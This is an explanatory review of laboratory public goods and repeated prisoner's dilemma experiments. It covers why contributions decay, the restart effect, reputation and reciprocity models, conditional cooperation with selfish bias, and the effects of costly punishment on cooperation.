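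When giving paid more than keeping, players kept their tokens only 4% of the time. When keeping a token paid one and a half times as much as giving it, they still gave 27% of their tokens. Carelessness alone can't easily explain this difference, because it should cause mistakes in both situations. But the generosity was modest. The single switching point that best fitted all players was an *r* of 1.1 times *V*, close to pure self-interest, and it misclassified 12.5% of choices. When Palfrey and Prisbrey fitted a switching point to each player's ten-round games separately, a selfish one fitted best in 56% of them. This figure somewhat favours self-interest, because they broke ties by choosing the switching point closest to it.

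Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997) concluded in *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, the published version of the study, that warm glow, the satisfaction of giving itself, was low on average and varied from person to person. They rejected altruism, meaning concern for how much others gain, which should make people give more readily when each token brings the others more.

Contributions hardly decayed in this game, and Palfrey and Prisbrey attributed the slight decline to players making fewer errors in later rounds. To check that their students or procedures were not responsible for the lack of decay, they ran one session in which every player had the same fixed return, equivalent to an MPCR of 0.3. Contributions started high and decayed, much as Isaac and Walker had found.

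Palfrey and Prisbrey tested whether contributions decay only when players can judge one another's generosity. When returns are private, a large contribution might come from a kind player or from one whose return made giving profitable. In two sessions they revealed everybody's returns, and players gave no more than before and possibly less. Palfrey and Prisbrey said they could not explain why varying the returns made such a difference.

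*Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1996) used the same design to compare Partners with Strangers, with 48 economics students in Barcelona. The best common switching point was exactly the selfish one for both groups. If Partners had been building reputations, they should have given at higher values of *r*. Their error rate was about 3.5 percentage points lower than Strangers', and errors became rarer with experience. Average contributions did not decay. Out of nine tokens, Partners gave an average of 3.39 in the first five rounds and 3.53 in the last five, while Strangers gave 3.78 and then 3.64.

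When Palfrey and Prisbrey left out the choices in which players earned more by giving, mistakes could again only raise contributions. Contributions now decayed considerably, and Strangers gave more than Partners, as in Andreoni's experiment. On this evidence, both of Andreoni's main findings for the first ten rounds could result from mistakes, because players make fewer of them as they practise and Strangers make more than Partners.

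Andreoni and Croson considered this the most convincing explanation of the difference between Partners and Strangers, and thought that more erratic behaviour among Strangers could account for the mixed results of the thirteen comparisons. That seems doubtful, because extra mistakes in an ordinary game should make Strangers give more, but in Keser and van Winden's experiment they gave less than half as much as Partners. Keser and van Winden also found no significant difference in how much contributions varied within the groups.

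### Decay without strategy, recovery without forgetting

Strangers' contributions decayed in both Andreoni's and Keser and van Winden's experiments, so decay does not require players to build reputations and then exploit them. Strategy may still affect how much Partners contribute and how their contributions fall at the end. The restart effect rules out learning about the payoffs as the only cause of decay. It is equally strong evidence against an explanation based only on errors, since players who have learned to avoid mistakes should not start making them again just because the experimenter announces a new game.

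Players almost certainly learn something. When Andreoni paid people by rank, their contributions fell to a fifth of the original level within six rounds, and it is hard to see what besides learning could have caused this. But the experiments' results differ on how much of the ordinary decline learning explains, and neither Andreoni nor Palfrey and Prisbrey asked players what they expected others to give. A Partner who gave 25 tokens after the restart might have been trying to persuade her groupmates to cooperate, or she might have expected them to make a fresh start and been willing to do the same.

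## 1982 to 2018: Why contributions drop before a known last round

Giving early to encourage others makes sense only if they might respond. Backward induction rules out such a response when players are known to be selfish. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out what happens if one player is not quite sure that the other is selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The game resembles a two-person public goods game in which each player must give everything or nothing.

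### How a small doubt sustains cooperation

Suppose Rosa and Carl play a known number of rounds. In each round they earn 1 point each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns *a*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator earns *b*, which is negative. Rosa is selfish, but Carl thinks there is a small probability *q* that she plays Tit-for-Tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying his previous move.

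If Rosa ever makes a move that a Tit-for-Tat player would not make, such as defecting just after Carl has cooperated, she reveals that she is selfish. Backward induction then applies, and both earn nothing for the rest of the game.

Carl can cooperate until Rosa defects and then defect for good. With *n* rounds left, he gets *n* points if she plays Tit-for-Tat. If she doesn't, at worst he gets a negative payoff, *b*, once. If she plays Tit-for-Tat with probability *q*, he can therefore expect at least *qn* + *b* points. With *q* = 0.1, *b* = −1 and 50 rounds left, that is 4 points.

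Rosa can earn almost as much as Carl by playing Tit-for-Tat herself, since their totals then differ by at most *a* − *b*. The value of imitating Tit-for-Tat therefore grows with the number of rounds left, while defecting brings her at most *a* once. Kreps and colleagues show that she will certainly imitate Tit-for-Tat as long as the number of rounds left exceeds

(2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*) / *q*

The number of rounds in which anyone defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on *q* but not on the length of the game, so making the game longer adds rounds of cooperation.

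This guarantee is of little use for a ten-round experiment. If *a* is 1.5, *b* is −1 and *q* is 0.1, Rosa is certain to imitate only while more than 72 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are far too cautious. Even if Carl were sure that Rosa played Tit-for-Tat, their formula would allow defection in the last ten rounds, although he should defect only in the last one.

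The result also depends on the kind of doubt. If Carl suspects that Rosa enjoys mutual cooperation, but both know that he does not, they defect throughout. If each suspects that the other enjoys it, they may cooperate, but they may also defect from the start. Much less doubt is enough when it is about whether Rosa plays Tit-for-Tat. They can then cooperate even if both know that she is selfish, provided that she isn't sure Carl knows it.

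Keser and van Winden point out that this is hard to apply to their public goods game. A player can build a personal reputation only if the others see what she gives, and players in their game, like those in Andreoni's, saw only the group total.

### Giving early to people who reciprocate

Ambrus and Pathak (2006), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, explain why players give early in public goods games even when everyone knows who is selfish. In their model, selfish players care only about money, while reciprocal players want to give more when others have given more or seem about to. A selfish player may give early because doing so leads reciprocal players to give later.

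A simplified example uses Andreoni's parameters, with five players, 50 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5. Three players are reciprocators, who each give the average of what the other four gave in the previous round. One is a free rider who never gives. The fifth is selfish but thinks ahead.

If the selfish player gives one more token, she loses 0.5 at once. In the next round, each reciprocator sees that the average of the other four was a quarter of a token higher, and gives a quarter more. Together the three reciprocators give 0.75 tokens more, of which the selfish player gets back 0.375. In the round after that, each reciprocator gives an eighth of a token more in response to the other two's increase, which brings her another 0.1875. Her returns now total 0.5625, more than the 0.5 she lost. So an extra token pays only if at least two rounds remain after the current one.

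In a ten-round game, she should therefore give everything up to round 8 and nothing after that. If the reciprocators start at 25 tokens, the contributions are:

| | Rounds 1 to 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Each reciprocator | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **25** | **15** | **7.5** |

The selfish player earns 656 cents this way, compared with 575 if she never gives. The average contribution stays level for eight rounds and then collapses, so the example produces no gradual decline. That requires a further assumption. For instance, if a selfish player's first few tokens influence the reciprocators more than her later ones, she will reduce her contribution in steps as the end approaches.

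Ambrus and Pathak prove that contributions never rise from one round to the next if reciprocity meets five conditions, which they admit are strong. For example, reciprocal players must never return more than they receive, and a late contribution must not influence them more than an early one. The model also implies higher contributions in longer games and after a restart, because selfish players then have more rounds to benefit. But it implies that nobody gives in a one-shot game, so it can't explain why Strangers give anything, which Ambrus and Pathak leave to learning.

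### Testing the idea

Ambrus and Pathak tested their model in Boston with 140 people, who played ten-round public goods games in groups of four with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. In two sessions, people played six games. After each game, they had a 25% chance of staying with the same group for another ten rounds, which produced many restarts among experienced players.

In one of these sessions, players predicted the others' contributions before each game. In the last restarted games, they expected an average of 10.9 tokens in the first round, 7.1 in the fifth and 2.2 in the tenth. The actual averages were 10.4, 4.8 and 1.6. Of 16 players, 11 predicted that nobody would give anything in round 10, yet all 11 contributed in round 1, giving more than half of their tokens on average. It is therefore very unlikely that they stopped giving because the decline surprised them.

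The researchers identified selfish players using a separate game in which people could return a favour. Those they classed as selfish returned nothing, and those they classed as reciprocal returned about as much as they had received. In the public goods games that followed, selfish players last gave in round 5.2 on average and reciprocal players in round 7.4. Selfish players also gave more when they had three reciprocal groupmates (7.2 tokens) than when they had one (4.8), as one would expect if they were trying to influence the reciprocal players.

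However, the model predicts that no selfish player will contribute for longer than a reciprocal one. In groups with three selfish players, the reciprocal player made the last contribution in only three of eight cases, compared with the two expected by chance.

It is also doubtful that early giving paid. In the restarted games, players gave 0.73 tokens more in round 2 for each additional token that their groupmates had given on average in round 1. One player's extra token raises this average by a third of a token for each of three groupmates, so together they give 0.73 more and she gets back 0.29, less than the 0.6 that giving the token cost her. Ambrus and Pathak suggest that later rounds make up the difference, but they did not estimate this. If the groupmates kept responding to one another at the same rate, she would eventually recover about 0.57, still slightly less than her cost.

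Keser and van Winden counted a player as showing end-game behaviour if she gave nothing from some round until the end, after giving something in at least half of the earlier rounds. Of the 40 Partners, 24 met this definition, as did 62 of the 120 Strangers. Leaving out people who always gave nothing or always gave everything, the proportions were 63% and 64%. Strangers had no groupmates to influence, so stopping before the end is not in itself a sign of strategy. The definition also covers people who lost patience a few rounds before the end. The stronger evidence for strategy is that the Partners' average stayed fairly high until it fell sharply near the end.

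Even a sharp fall may have another cause. People who like to match others may stop contributing because they expect the others to stop. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, mention two experiments designed to separate this motive from strategic cooperation, and both found that cooperation was mainly strategic.

### Does defection move earlier with experience?

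If players learn that others stop giving in the last round, they may stop one round before that, and then one round earlier still. If this continues, it could remove all cooperation, as backward induction predicts. Economists call this process unravelling and have studied it mostly in the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 German students played 25 games of ten rounds each, changing opponents after each game. The students first had to learn to cooperate. In the fifth game, only 5 of 18 pairs cooperated for at least four rounds in a row and then, once someone defected, both defected until the end. By the 21st game, all 18 pairs fitted this pattern or cooperated throughout. Selten and Stoecker saw this as a problem for the theory of Kreps and colleagues, which predicts the pattern even for beginners.

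Once the students had learned to cooperate, they planned to defect earlier and earlier. The average round in which they intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. When the opponent had defected first, Selten and Stoecker had to infer the student's intention, mainly from written reasons and predictions. They explained the shift toward earlier defection with a simple learning rule. A player whose opponent defects first, or in the same round, may plan to defect one round earlier next time. A player who defects first may wait one round longer, since the opponent might have gone on cooperating. Selten and Stoecker could not tell whether cooperation would eventually disappear or settle at some level.

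Later results seemed contradictory. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues directly and judged that it predicted behaviour well. But players in their experiment first defected later as they played more games, on average in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last.

Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments, including this one, and ran a new one with up to 30 games per person. They found that people gradually learn to use threshold strategies. A player using one cooperates until a chosen round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for the rest of the game. Beginners often defect early and then try to cooperate again. As they stop doing this, the average first defection can move later even if nobody plans to cooperate for longer.

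In the new experiment's eight-round game with the more favourable payoffs, first-round cooperation rose from 80% in the first 15 games to 88% in the rest, while last-round cooperation fell from 9% to 3%. Among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier every ten games.

Longer games also produced more cooperation, which might mean that people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. To test this, Embrey and colleagues calculated how confident a player must be that her partner will cooperate until someone defects before doing the same is worth the risk. They chose payoffs that put this threshold at a probability of about 41% in both a four-round and an eight-round game. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two, so game length seems to matter mainly because a longer game offers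 more to gain from cooperating.

Unravelling can be very slow. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and used it to simulate a thousand games. In the favourable eight-round game, cooperation was still declining after a thousand games but remained common in the early rounds. Under the other three conditions, it soon fell below 10%.

The experiments by Ambrus and Pathak give some evidence on whether the same thing happens in public goods games. In their session without predictions, groups gave an average of 10.8 tokens in the seventh round of restarted games played between the session's 21st and 40th rounds, but only 2.8 in the seventh round of those played between the 41st and 60th. This is only weak evidence of unravelling, because the averages come from just six groups and four groups, and the session with predictions shows no such shift.

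Experience can also teach people that cooperation pays. In *Play it Again*, Kamei and Putterman let people choose their partners in two-person contribution games, using information about how much each person had given. Over four games of ten rounds, cooperation grew when the gains were high and the information was good, but there were also signs that people were defecting earlier.

### Players who resist unravelling

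Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tracked unravelling for much longer than a laboratory session allows. They recruited people online to play 20 ten-round games on each of 20 consecutive weekdays, and 94 people completed the experiment. Apart from a constant, the payoffs matched those of a two-player public goods game with an MPCR of two thirds, in which each player contributes all or nothing.

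First defections came earlier in the game each day for about a week, after which day-to-day changes were no longer statistically significant. In at least 80% of their games after that point, 36 players (38%) kept cooperating until their partner defected. From the second day on, these "resilient cooperators" earned less than the others, who learned to defect just before the end. One player who gave up on cooperating complained, "I was only being cheated over and over again in the final rounds."

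Mao and colleagues argue that resilient cooperators also limit how early the other players start defecting. If enough partners will cooperate to the end, a selfish player loses money by defecting too soon. In simulations with 40% resilient cooperators, cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games. When their share was below about 10%, the selfish players eventually defected from the first round.

The simulations assume that resilient cooperators never give up, which a month-long experiment can't establish. Embrey and colleagues also found that removing the most cooperative people from their simulations made only a limited difference. Mao's experiment was unusually favourable to cooperation. By the measure Embrey and colleagues used, a player needed to expect only an 11% chance of meeting a cooperative partner for cooperation to be worthwhile, compared with 19% in their own most favourable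 game.

Results for pairs also do not necessarily carry over to larger groups. In a pair, a player who responds to defection by no longer cooperating hurts only the defector, but in a public goods game she also hurts groupmates who are still contributing, and they may then stop too.

### Known, random and unknown endings

If the approaching end causes the drop, hiding it should prevent the drop. Experimenters have hidden it by telling players nothing about the game's length, or by ending the game at random with a probability that the players know. With a random ending, another round is always possible, so even selfish players can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop giving if anyone else stops. In theory, a much smaller change is enough, since Neyman (1999) proved in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that cooperation becomes possible if the game's length is almost, but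 not quite, common knowledge.

*Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (Anderson, Hicks and Turscak, 2024) compared known and random endings with 180 students in fixed groups of four. Each student had five tokens a round, and the MPCR was 0.5. Some games lasted six rounds and others eleven, and the students knew which. In the remaining games, the experimenters threw a die after each round and stopped if it showed a six, so the expected length was six rounds.

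Contributions began at about 2.5 tokens in all three kinds of game and stayed similar until round 5. In round 6, they fell steeply in the six-round games, which were about to end, but stayed around 2.2 tokens in the others. Contributions later recovered to about 2.5 tokens in the random games and fell to about 0.5 in the eleven-round games. Since the drop came at different times in the six-round and eleven-round games, the number of rounds played can't explain it. The later comparison between the random and eleven-round games is less secure, because only about four of the 15 random games would be expected to last until round 8.

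Results from other experiments are more consistent about the end of the game than about the overall level of contributions. Anderson and colleagues report that Tan and Wei found that contributions dropped steeply late in the game when the ending was known but not when it was random, and that average contributions did not differ significantly. *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) also found no significant difference overall, although a random ending raised contributions in the groups of four most like Anderson's. In the prisoner's dilemma, Dal Bó found more cooperation with random endings, while Normann and Wallace found no significant difference between known, unknown and random ones.

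### How much of the decline is an end drop?

This table shows the percentage of tokens contributed in several ten-round games with a known last round. The last column gives the end drop as a share of the whole decline. The end drop is the fall in round 10 minus the average fall per round up to round 9.

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Share of decline in round 10 | Share beyond earlier trend |
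|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni, Partners | 48.2 | 27.4 | 11.6 | 43% | 36% |
| Andreoni, Strangers | 50.8 | 28.0 | 24.4 | 14% | 3% |
| Isaac, Walker and Thomas, MPCR 0.3 | 43 | 20 | 17 | 12% | 0% |
| Ambrus and Pathak, late restarts, no predictions | 54.7 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 11% | 0% |
| Ambrus and Pathak, late restarts, with predictions | 50.3 | 22.3 | 11.5 | 28% | 19% |

The end drop accounts for at most about a third of the decline in these games, and almost none of it in three of the five cases. It accounts for more of the decline in Keser and van Winden's Partners, whose contributions had not declined steadily before the end.

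These shares may understate the role of strategy, because players who expect others to stop in round 10 can stop sooner. In Ambrus and Pathak's session without predictions, contributions fell fastest between rounds 5 and 7 and had almost disappeared by round 9, so they could fall little further in round 10. But stopping early for strategic reasons can't explain the decline among Andreoni's Strangers, who had no lasting group to influence.

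## 2000 to 2010: Conditional cooperation with a selfish bias

Strangers might give less over time simply because they see others giving less. Conditional cooperators, as economists call them, contribute more when others do or when they expect others to. They could produce both decay and the restart effect without acting strategically, as long as their expectations fall during a game and recover when a new one begins.

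By the end of a game, most players have stopped giving. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a count from the last round of 12 experiments, in which 73% of 1,042 players gave nothing. Perhaps most people are free riders who take several rounds to stop giving, or perhaps many would have kept giving if others in their group had given more.

A record of contributions can't show whether a player is matching the others or has noticed that giving loses money. If she gives 5 tokens after the others gave 5, either explanation fits. To find out, we have to know what she would have given if the others had given 15.

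### A contribution for every case

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested whether 44 students in Zurich would base their contributions on what others gave. The students played once in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Each student first chose an unconditional contribution, then filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, rounded to whole tokens from 0 to 20.

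To make both decisions count, the experimenters used a die throw after everyone had finished to pick one member of each group. She contributed whatever her table listed for the average contribution of the other three. If the others had given 4, 6 and 8 tokens, and her table had a 5 next to an average of 6, the pot received 23 tokens. Economists call this the strategy method, which Selten proposed in 1967. With only one round to play, a player who wants only money should enter zero for all 21 entries in the table.

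Thirteen students (30%) entered 21 zeros. Another 22 (50%) gave more when the others gave more. Six (14%) roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these types.

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest tended to give less, and only 12% of the entries in their tables were higher than the average they were responding to. This tendency to give somewhat less than others give, or are expected to give, is the selfish bias. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that free riders and selfish bias together would make contributions spiral downwards in a repeated game, though their students had played only once.

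### Two routes to a similar decline

Either cause would be enough without the other. Suppose that three players always give exactly what the other members of their group gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth is a free rider. The three start at 12 tokens. Each of them sees two players giving 12 and one giving nothing, an average of 8, so each gives 8 in the next round. Every further round cuts their contributions by a third. Now suppose instead that there is no free rider, but all four players give 75% of the others' last average. The contributions are:

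| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three perfect matchers, with a free rider | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Each of four players who give 75% | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

Nobody could reliably tell these paths apart in the noise of a real experiment. But if the free rider left, the perfect matchers would keep giving 12 tokens indefinitely, while the players who give 75% would give less and less in any group. Their expectations also differ. In round 2, a matcher who expects the others to give 8 tokens gives 8, whereas a biased player expects 12 and gives 9. Separating the two causes therefore takes data on what players expect others to give and how much they would give in response.

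Expectations may also differ from the start. Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and Smith (2017), in *Belief heterogeneity and contributions decay among conditional cooperators in public goods games*, point out that a conditional cooperator who expects nothing from the others will give nothing, and so look like a free rider. They argue that a mixture of optimists and pessimists can itself produce decay, but this happens only if the optimists cut their contributions by more than the pessimists raise theirs. For example, if two perfect matchers start at 12 tokens and two at 0, the optimists see the others give an average of 4 and the pessimists see an average of 8. In the next round they give 4 and 8, so the group's average stays at 6.

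### Measuring preferences and expectations separately

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had the same 140 students fill in the contribution table and play ten rounds as Strangers, again in groups of four with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. The table came first in three of the six sessions and second in the other three. In every round, each student also guessed what the other three would give on average and earned a little extra for an accurate guess.

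A student's table and her guess about the others' average contribution can predict how much she will contribute. If her table lists a contribution of 5 when the others average 8, and she expects them to average 8, she should give 5.

In their tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, 23% were free riders, 12% gave more as others gave more but only up to a point, then gave less, and 10% fitted no type. Average contributions started at 8 tokens and fell by about 0.6 tokens a round. Contributions and guesses about others' contributions both fell in all six sessions, and contributions were almost always below guesses.

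Fischbacher and Gächter then estimated how students revised their expectations. On average, a student expected

0.415 × (what the others gave last round) + 0.569 × (what she expected last round) + 0.118

A student who expected 10 tokens and saw 6 would therefore expect 8.3 next time, moving a bit less than halfway towards what she saw. The first two numbers add up to 0.984, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, so students didn't grow more pessimistic unless others gave less than expected.

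They estimated contributions in a similar way:

0.242 × (the contribution her table predicts) + 0.666 × (what she expects) − 0.473

If the others give an average of 8 tokens, the average table lists a contribution of about 4.4. In the ten rounds, a student with this table who expected the others to average 8 would give about 5.9, which is still less than she expected from them. Students were therefore more cooperative there than in their tables. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some of them may have been trying to encourage the whole room to cooperate, even though the groups kept changing.

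These estimates let them simulate the game with one cause removed at a time. Every simulation started from the students' real contributions and guesses in round 1 and used the real groupings.

| What simulated players gave | What they expected | Resulting contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what they expected | The others' last average | Stayed at 8 tokens |
| Exactly what they expected | The estimated rule | Stayed at about 8 tokens |
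| Based on their own tables | The others' last average | Fell much faster than the real ones |
| Based on their own tables | The estimated rule | Followed the real path closely |
| Based on one average table for everyone | The estimated rule | Close to the real path, but levelled off near the end |

The way people form expectations can't cause the decline, since contributions stay level when simulated players match what they expect others to give. It does slow the decline, because people hold on to part of their old expectations. Contributions fall only when the simulated players follow the tables, in which most people give less than others do. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that selfish bias causes the decline and that free riders only speed it up.

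The good fit in the fourth row is less impressive than it looks, because they estimated the rules from the same ten rounds that the simulation reproduces. It is also a fit of averages, and the correlation between simulated and real individual contributions was only 0.46. The comparison between the rows is stronger evidence, because the simulations in which players match their expectations show no decline at all.

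The simulation with one average table is weaker evidence than it seems that contributions can decay without free riders. The average includes the free riders' zeros, so the simulation spreads free riding evenly over all players instead of removing it. In the average table, a player gives 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token of the others' average contribution. As a rough correction, excluding the 32 students who entered only zeros raises these figures to about 1.24 and 0.55. If players responded this way to the previous round's average, contributions would still fall from 8 tokens to just under 3. The decay therefore doesn't require free riders, but they add more to it than the simulation suggests at first.

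*Genetic Susceptibility for Individual Cooperation Preferences*, which also measured players' expectations, found the same pattern over ten rounds. Contributions started at about half of the endowment and fell together with expectations, staying slightly below them. Players' initial expectations still influenced what they expected in the second round, but this influence soon faded.

### Playing without results

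If people give less because they see others giving less, contributions should stop falling when players see nothing. Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009), in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation*, tested this with 36 students in Bari, who played ten rounds as Partners in groups of three with an MPCR of 0.5. Half of them learned after each round what their partners had given and what they themselves had earned. The other half learned nothing until the experiment was over. All of them guessed their partners' contributions in each round and earned more for better guesses. The averages, as percentages of the endowment, were:

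| | Round 1 | Round 10 | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With results: contributions | 35 | 14 | 24 |
| With results: guesses | 43 | 21 | 33 |
| Without results: contributions | 39 | 47 | 41 |
| Without results: guesses | 47 | 58 | 51 |

Contributions decayed only among students who saw results. Those who saw none still gave nearly half of their money in the last round, when giving could have no strategic benefit. They couldn't have influenced their partners in earlier rounds either. Thinking about the same problem ten times without seeing results was evidently not enough to teach them to free ride.

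The experiment by Neugebauer and colleagues rules out learning by reflection alone, but it can't separate disappointment with other people from disappointment with the money. The students without results didn't see their own earnings either, so they couldn't learn which choices paid. Neugebauer and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that selfish bias and falling expectations are the only explanation left. The experiment was also small, with only six groups in the condition where contributions fell.

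A link between guesses and contributions could also arise because people who intend to give assume that others are like them. If so, free riders should expect less from others than conditional cooperators do. But Neugebauer and colleagues report that in an earlier analysis by Fischbacher and Gächter, players of different types made indistinguishable guesses, which counts against this explanation.

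### Expecting too much and too little

The students in Bari expected too much of their partners throughout, and the error did not shrink significantly. When they saw results, they guessed on average that their partners would give 8.3 percentage points more than they themselves gave, and they overestimated their partners by the same amount. The two gaps are equal because, averaged over a whole group, what players give equals what their partners give. If people on average give less than they expect from their partners, they must therefore expect more than they get. Neugebauer and colleagues add that contributions would probably have declined more steeply if the students had been more realistic.

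On a larger scale, people seem to make the opposite mistake and expect too little cooperation from others. *Homo cooperans* (2026), by the economist Armin Falk and colleagues, reports on an experiment in which 101,123 people in 125 countries played a two-player cooperation game for money. According to the University of Bonn (2026), 69% chose to cooperate, but participants systematically underestimated how willing others were to do so. Their choices depended on these expectations, their own preferences and their views about what people ought to do, and the strength of each influence varied between countries.

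The two results can be reconciled. A player in Bari could give 35% while expecting 43%, but somebody who must either cooperate or refuse can't give slightly less than she expects others to give. Suppose that everyone expects 60% of people to cooperate and is willing to cooperate as long as most others do. Then everyone cooperates, and everyone has underestimated the others. So the global result doesn't show that selfish bias is absent outside the laboratory. It is more relevant to where contributions start than to how they fall. Conditional cooperators who are too pessimistic will start lower than they would if they knew how willing others were to cooperate, and the first results may pleasantly surprise them.

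### Grouping like with like

If free riders cause the decline, conditional cooperators should keep giving when they play only with one another, but if selfish bias is enough, their contributions should still fall. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, discuss experiments by Gächter and Thöni and by Burlando and Guala, who sorted people into groups of similar players. They report a common finding that cooperation stays high throughout the game when non-selfish players meet only one another. Chaudhuri (2010), in *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, a survey of work after Ledyard's, also lists sorting, advice and expressions of disapproval among the methods that sustain contributions.

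This fits the account of matchers and a free rider better than the claim that free riders are unnecessary. But a small selfish bias can be hard to see in ten rounds. If players give 95% of the others' last average, a group that starts at 12 tokens will still be giving 7.6 in round 10, and more if they revise their expectations slowly. Sorting also puts the most cooperative people together, and some of them have no bias. In Zurich, 13 of the 140 students had tables that matched the others perfectly on average. A typical player's bias may therefore be enough to reduce contributions in a mixed group, while contributions in a group sorted for cooperation hardly decline during an experiment.

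### Paying to punish

In an ordinary public goods game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free rider only by giving less. Fehr and Gächter also let players punish each other. They had 112 students in Zurich play in groups of four, with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each groupmate had given and could then assign each of them up to ten points. Each point cut the target's earnings from that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and ten cost 30.

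Selfish players would never punish a Stranger, because it costs them money and brings nothing back. If everyone were selfish and knew it, the new option should make no difference. It made a very large one. The average contributions, in tokens, were:

| | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers without punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Strangers with punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Partners without punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
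| Partners with punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Punishment also removed the drop in contributions at the end of the game. In the last round, 82.5% of Partners gave all their tokens when punishment was possible, while 53% of the same people gave nothing when it wasn't. Players could still punish after the last contributions, so this result makes sense if people will punish without any prospect of future gain.

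Contributions changed as soon as punishment was introduced or removed. Some students played the first ten rounds without punishment, and their contributions had decayed by round 10. When they learned that the next ten rounds would include punishment, they gave much more in round 11, before anyone had been punished. All six groups of Partners who played in this order gave more in round 11 than in round 1. Among students who played with punishment first, contributions dropped in round 11, when it was removed, and then decayed. Slow trial and error can't explain such sudden changes, so many players must have been responding to what they expected others to do.

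They may have expected others to be generous, or they may have expected to be punished for giving little. Among Partners, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. If a player keeps all her tokens while the other three give 20 each, she earns 44 tokens, but that much punishment leaves her with about 14. She would have earned 32 by giving all her tokens. A selfish player who foresees this will contribute, so high contributions under punishment don't prove that the contributors care about fairness. The punishers' behavior, especially among Strangers, is better evidence of a motive beyond money.

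People who were punished usually took the point. Partners who received punishment after giving less than their full endowment gave more in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. Among Strangers the figures were 78% and 3.8 tokens. (Players saw individual contributions only in the rounds with punishment, and otherwise only the group's total, so some of the difference between the conditions could come from this extra information.)

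Punishment destroys money, and in the early rounds groups earned less with it than without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20% more by the last round. Strangers gained only in the last two rounds. This left open whether punishment would pay in a longer game. Gächter, Renner and Sefton had 207 people play in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds (Yong, 2008, *Why punishment is worth it in the end*). A player could spend one token to deduct three from another player.

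Punishment raised contributions by 3.6 tokens in the ten-round games and by 9.6 in the fifty-round games. Players who could punish earned 4.7 tokens a round less than those who couldn't in the short games, but about 3 more in the long ones. Players in the long games gave more and punished less even in the first ten rounds, so they apparently took the length of the game into account from the start. Average earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round. Players rarely have to punish once everybody believes the threat, and the magazine *Reason* quotes the researchers' conclusion that, in the long run, "the costs of punishment become negligible".

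Such success depends on whom people punish. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran the game with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, and in some of these this was enough to cancel the benefit for cooperation. Punishment also works less well when players can't be sure what others have given. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) found that under such uncertainty, ordinary punishment lowered people's net earnings even in long games, and very severe punishment left them about as well off as no punishment.

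### Choosing a group that punishes

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, examines whether people would choose to live with punishment if they could avoid it. Twelve people played for 30 rounds, choosing in each round whether to join a group with sanctions or a group without. Each group played its own public goods game, with 20 tokens per player and a pot that grew by 60%. Every player then received another 20 tokens, which those in the group with sanctions could spend on rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target.

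Players at first avoided the group with sanctions but then increasingly joined it. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports that by the last round, 93% of the 84 participants had chosen the group with sanctions. They gave 19.3 tokens on average and earned 51.4, close to the 52 they would have earned if everyone had given everything and nobody had used sanctions. The rest gave 3.2 tokens and earned 41.9.

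The contributions are remarkable because the return on a token (the MPCR) was only 0.13 with all twelve players in one group. Contributions usually decay severely at low returns unless groups are very large.

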